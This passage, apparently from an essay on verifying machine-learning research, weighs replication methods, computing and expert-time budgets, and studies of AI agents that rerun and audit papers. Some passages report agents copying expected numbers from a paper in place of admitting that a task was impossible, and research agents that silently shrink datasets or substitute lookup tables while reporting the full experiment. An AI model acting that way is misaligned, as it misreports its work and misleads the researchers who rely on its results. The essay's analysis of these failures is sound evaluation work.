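Researchers can settle some of this beforehand. The SCORE teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the study began. Most of the replications were also large enough to detect the original effect almost every time (the median chance was 99.6%). If the team behind B agrees in advance that the new tasks are a fair test, it can't easily object to them after a failure.

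The rest requires further experiments that change one thing at a time. The checker can run both the original code and the new code on the old and new tasks. Suppose that, with enough runs to make the errors small, B's average lead in points is as follows.

| | Original 500 tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' code | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| New code | 1.9 | 0.0 |

B leads on the original tasks with either program, so the new code did not cause the failure. The lead disappears when the tasks change. If the top row had been 2.0 and 2.0 and the bottom row 0 and 0, the change of tasks would not have been the cause, and the checker would have compared the two programs.

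The pattern in the table still has two possible explanations. B may have benefited from leaked answers, or it may be better only at the kind of task in the original set. To tell which is right, the checker can write new tasks that closely resemble the old ones. If B leads on these too, the claim was true but too broad. If it doesn't, a leak becomes more likely. The checker can then test for one directly by asking the model to complete the old tasks from their opening lines, as Wu and colleagues did with mathematics problems.

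Disagreements about analysis can be handled similarly. Aczel and colleagues suggest applying the competing analyses to several replications. Suppose B leads under the lenient scoring rule but not under the strict one. If the same thing happens on five fresh sets of tasks, the result does depend on the scoring rule, and the researchers have to ask which rule better reflects what they mean by solving a task. If B leads under each rule on some sets and not others, with no pattern, the original difference between the rules was probably noise.

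## What each check costs, and how much of it AI agents can take over

The checks that can test a claim take more computing and more expert time than a rerun, and expert time is scarcer. AI agents have cut the expert time needed for some checks but barely changed it for others.

### The computing bill

For a comparison like the one between A and B, computing costs

runs × methods × tuning trials × cost per run.

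A tuning trial is one run with one candidate choice of settings. If the authors keep their existing settings, the factor for tuning trials is 1. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $0.20, so a run on all 500 tasks costs $100. Real prices differ widely between models, but another price would change every row below by the same factor.

| What the authors do | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run each method once | 1 × 2 × 1 × $100 | $200 |
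| Run each method nine times | 9 × 2 × 1 × $100 | $1,800 |
| Run each method nine times, with a new search over 50 settings for every run | 9 × 2 × 50 × $100 | $90,000 |

The sample-size formula gave nine runs for a 2-point lead. Full retuning costs 450 times as much as the original comparison, and few research groups would spend that much to find out whether a lead of ten tasks is real.

Tuning each method once and randomizing everything else is cheaper and gives up little. In the 2021 experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, it cut the computing 51-fold. In the example, it would cost 2 × (50 + 9) × $100 = $11,800, about an eighth of the full price. The saving is smaller than 51-fold because only nine runs share each search. But one lucky or unlucky search affects all nine runs of a method.

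The formula also shows why authors neglect baselines. Tuning B but running A with old settings saves $5,000 of the $11,800 and probably widens B's lead.

Adding tasks can replace some of the runs, but writing them takes expert time. For the general claim that B is better, the 50 runs of each method on 500 tasks would cost $10,000, while eight runs of each on 1,000 tasks would cost $3,200. The larger set saves $6,800 in computing, but somebody has to write and check 500 new tasks, which would take 500 hours of skilled work even at an hour each. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce experiments from six areas of science and engineering, needed about ten hours of doctoral-level work per task. New tasks therefore make most sense when many papers can share them.

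### Agents that rerun social science

Reruns now need far less expert time than they used to. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original data and code of 54 papers and set them 221 tasks, such as finding the value of a particular coefficient. They call this test SocSci-Repro-Bench, and the table gives averages over three runs.

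| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks that ended without an answer | 0% | 17.8% |

The authors' files often lacked necessary packages or pointed to folders that existed only on somebody's computer. Claude Code fixed all these problems without help. Two years earlier, the best agent on a similar benchmark, CORE-Bench, had completed only 19% of the hardest tasks.

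The percentages measure how well the agents performed, not how reproducible social science is. Alizadeh and colleagues excluded results that were not identical in three manual runs, so a perfect agent would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, agents will also be given some packages that nobody can run.

Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Given only the data and code, Claude Code and Codex both recognized every impossible task. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code was right in only 19 of 30 attempts and Codex in 27 of 30. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

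Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to look for the defensible analyses closest to the published results. Codex fell to 18 of 30. Claude Code got 21, slightly more than with the paper alone, so access to the paper seems to have been enough to cause that agent's drop. That access had raised Claude Code's overall accuracy by only about one point. An editor who wants an independent rerun should therefore keep the results from the agent and compare the numbers afterwards.

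### Nineteen days, 2,226 papers

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited the public to use coding agents to try to reproduce papers accepted by the ICML conference. Each agent published a logbook of what it ran and found, and a language model judged the logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers. The computing was cheap by research standards. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the company offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants, which comes to at most $15,000, not counting what participants spent themselves.

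At least one claim passed in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim failed or was contested. Many of the remaining attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or the agent tested the claim only on a small scale.

These figures mix several kinds of check. Hugging Face told the agents to make an independent attempt even if the authors had released no code. It also let them replace a language model with a similar open one when that model wasn't the paper's contribution. A "verified" claim may therefore have passed a rerun, a reimplementation or a test with a different model, so the 51% is a poor estimate of how often reruns succeed. But allowing these other checks also let the project find errors that no rerun would have exposed.

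In one confirmed case, a theorem about robustness was flawed. In another, the program minimized a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. Padding tokens, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length, had distorted an evaluation. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them. The organizers contacted authors, who had confirmed several of the findings and begun corrections by the time Abid wrote.

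Other reported failures turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them. Abid concludes that people were still needed to notice flawed assumptions, interpret behaviour over long runs and assess results that don't reduce to a number. Hugging Face also had staff read the logbooks before confirming the winners of its own prizes, rather than relying on the automatic verdicts.

The contradictions between logbooks show what the automatic judge could and couldn't do. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. According to an unofficial count posted in reply to ProCreations, the second-place participant, there were 405 cases in which the same claim was verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One concerned a mathematical result that covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. An agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the result failed. Another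 tested four smaller values at three widths and concluded that the result held, dismissing a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence.

The same model, GLM-5.2, had judged both logbooks. It was checking whether the evidence in each logbook supported that logbook's verdict, so it could reasonably accept both. Somebody still had to compare the two and notice that the paper's statement includes the endpoint, which makes the failure at 2/3 the result that matters.

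### Sound engineering, rejected papers

Agents can now do most of the engineering for new research too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU time. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

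The agents debugged GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their code included a single script to regenerate all the results, so a rerun would presumably have succeeded. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

One agent had to design a detector for changes in the data given to a model. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". The other agent based its conclusions on personality traits that it appeared to have picked by hand. Both agents' numbers were right but didn't support their conclusions.

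The sample was very small, only two papers, because the review needed specialists in the exact question and took them days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. The test excluded Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

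*MLReplicate* (2026) compared automated and human reviews of machine-written papers. An automated reviewer accepted 10 of 37 papers, and three people then reviewed each of those 10 and were "markedly more critical". Selection alone would produce some of that gap, because some papers pass any noisy test by luck. People reviewed only the accepted papers, so the comparison can't show how many good papers the automated reviewer rejected.

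Authors can make these reviews more work by leaving out records that would have taken very little effort to keep, such as seeds and execution traces. Far more of the systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* release code than release either of these. Of the nine systems the survey examined that use their own results to decide what to do next, seven only rerun things mechanically, and one has a check claimed to be validated but not confirmed by anyone outside. Only the ninth, which predates language-model agents, has an externally validated check. The survey's coders agreed less often about autonomy than about released files, so these counts are rougher than those for code and seeds.

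### A budget for 100 papers

Suppose an institute wants to check 100 papers like the one about A and B. The prices below combine a few published figures with assumptions.

- An agent reruns each paper for $12, about the average in *RECLAIM*, and a person spends half an hour confirming the result from the log (assumed).
- Another agent compares the paper with its code for $10 (assumed). Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, found a median of seven discrepancies per paper this way. A person takes ten minutes over each (assumed).
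- Nine runs of both methods cost $1,800, and somebody spends an hour on the analysis (assumed).
- A specialist takes three eight-hour days to judge whether the experiment supports the claim. Kirgis and colleagues say only that this takes days.

| Check on all 100 papers | Computing | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun by an agent | $1,200 | 50 |
| Comparison of paper and code | $1,000 | 117 |
| Nine runs of each method | $180,000 | 100 |
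| Judgement by a specialist | almost nothing | 2,400 |
| Total | $182,200 | 2,667 |

Runs with new seeds use nearly all the computing, and the specialists account for 90% of the hours. The rerun accounts for a small share of both.

If the institute has only 1,000 expert hours, it can't judge every paper. After the rerun and the code comparison, it has 833 hours left, enough for 33 papers at 25 hours each for the new seeds and the specialist. If people had done the reruns, at eight hours each, only 83 hours would remain, enough for three papers, so the agents have already made a large difference. Eliminating the remaining expert time on reruns would save another 50 hours, enough for two more papers.

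The figure of 33 papers depends heavily on the assumption that a specialist needs three days for each. The institute can cover 92 papers if a specialist needs only one day, but 20 if a specialist needs a 40-hour week. Investigating failed reruns also takes time. If half of the 100 reruns fail and a person needs two hours to investigate each failure, that takes another 100 hours, enough to check four papers in full.

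### Could agents judge validity as well?

If the specialist's three days are the main expense, the obvious response is to have agents do that work too. They are improving quickly and can already do some of what specialists do.

The code comparison by Iversen and colleagues is probably the best example. Their system, AuditOwl, examined 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, retrieved code for 87 of them, and reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Most findings concerned missing code or differences between what a paper describes and what its code does. An agent that reads both the text and the code could report a problem like B's undisclosed restarts for a few dollars.

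The 1.7% measures only false alarms. How many faults AuditOwl missed matters more to an editor who wants to treat a clean audit as approval. Some faults also leave no trace in the files. For example, if the answers to the 500 tasks were in the language model's training data, neither B's code nor the paper would contain any sign of it.

Automated judges do better when an expert has specified what to look for. In *PaperBenchX*, an evaluator first reruns the agent's whole workflow from scratch, and a language model then scores much of the evidence against a hidden list of about 34 criteria per task. This distinguishes a program that runs from one that supports the claim. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 69% on running the experiments and 53% on validating the result, and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers. In one optics task, it got full marks for execution and 42% for validation.

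But the experts wrote those criteria as part of the ten hours they spent on each task. A newly submitted paper has no such list. If an expert needed ten hours to prepare one, doing so for all 100 of the institute's papers would use up the 1,000 hours. An agent could write the criteria instead, but it might leave out the same things that the author overlooked.

Some evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the set-up their research agents worked in. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, a mistake similar to the one it was supposed to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, ran experiments too small to support its conclusions.

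An AI auditor is less useful if it shares the author's weaknesses. Suppose 30 of 100 papers have a serious flaw. An auditor that catches 70% of the flaws lets nine flawed papers through. If the auditor is similar to the author, it may tend to miss the same flaws, and if it catches only 30% of them, 21 get through. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for current models, but it is sensible to use an auditor from another developer or one that hasn't seen the author's reasoning.

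An agent that performs a check can also cut corners. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, 2026) describes research agents that silently shrink a dataset, shorten training or replace a failed component with a lookup table. The code runs, but it isn't the experiment the agent reports. An agent that reimplemented B this way could appear to refute the claim when it had actually tested a different program.

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the important faults. Nguyen had objected to the leap from a few failed signals to a general conclusion, and the agent's own reviewer wrote that using six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". But the reviewer listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. The specialists seem to have added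 most by recognizing which objections were fatal.

The agent's reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this isn't enough to show good judgement, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested an early system's reviewer on ten papers written by people. The reviewer rejected nine, although human reviewers had accepted five of the ten. Today's models are far stronger, but a test of a reviewer still has to include good papers as well as bad ones.

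Human verdicts are an unreliable standard too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This helps the case for automation, because an agent doesn't have to be perfect to match a hurried reviewer. But it also makes agreement with reviewers weak evidence that an agent can judge validity. A better test would be to plant known flaws in sound papers and count how many the agent finds, or to compare its verdicts with later replications.

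Some research questions have answers that a program can check. A proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and anyone can time two programs to see which sorts a list faster. For A and B, an agent can work out whether the lead exceeds the variation between seeds, and it can often find out whether the code matches the description. It is harder to automate judgments about whether A had a fair chance, whether the 500 tasks represent the work that readers care about, or whether self-checking explains the lead. An agent can argue about these questions, perhaps very well, but no program can grade its answer until somebody decides what a fair test would be.

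The objection may still be right. Agents have gone from failing most reruns to completing most of them in about two years. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could speed up progress further, because developers could use it to train agents. But nobody has yet shown how often such a judge is right about claims that have no answer key.

### Choosing which claims to test

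If agents save an institute 750 hours of reruns, it has to decide how to use them. Kostakos (2026) proposes in *Ignore the Writing* that authors submit a short brief for people and a detailed appendix for machines. Machines would verify the experimental record, and people would decide whether the research is worth pursuing. A paper would need to pass both checks.

Kostakos is right that rerunning an analysis is a stronger check than a tired reviewer skimming the methods. But the proposal also needs a check that the appendix supports the brief, since even a complete and accurate appendix can fail to. People also have to choose which of the claims that pass are worth an expensive test.

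A rough calculation helps with that choice. The expert time that a check can be expected to save is

number of teams that would act on the claim × hours each would lose if it is false × chance that it is false × chance that the check finds out.

Suppose ten teams are about to switch from A to B, and each would waste 100 hours if B is no better. The claim that B is better has a 50% chance of being false, and the full check catches 80% of false claims. The check takes 25 hours and saves an expected 10 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400 hours. If only one team is interested and the claim is 90% likely to be true, the expected saving is only eight hours, so the team would do better to try B without running the check.

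These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the harm done when a good method wrongly fails a check. It also favours popular subjects, so an institute might spend some of its hours checking papers picked at random. That would show how often claims fail when nobody had a reason to doubt them, and would improve later estimates of the chance that a claim is false.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of check. If the main doubt about B is that the answers leaked, spending another $1,800 on nine more runs can't resolve it. The institute should use its expert hours on new tasks instead. If the leak is large, even 100 would be enough. For example, if B solves 33% of the old tasks but 15% of equally hard new ones, a single run is enough to suspect a leak.
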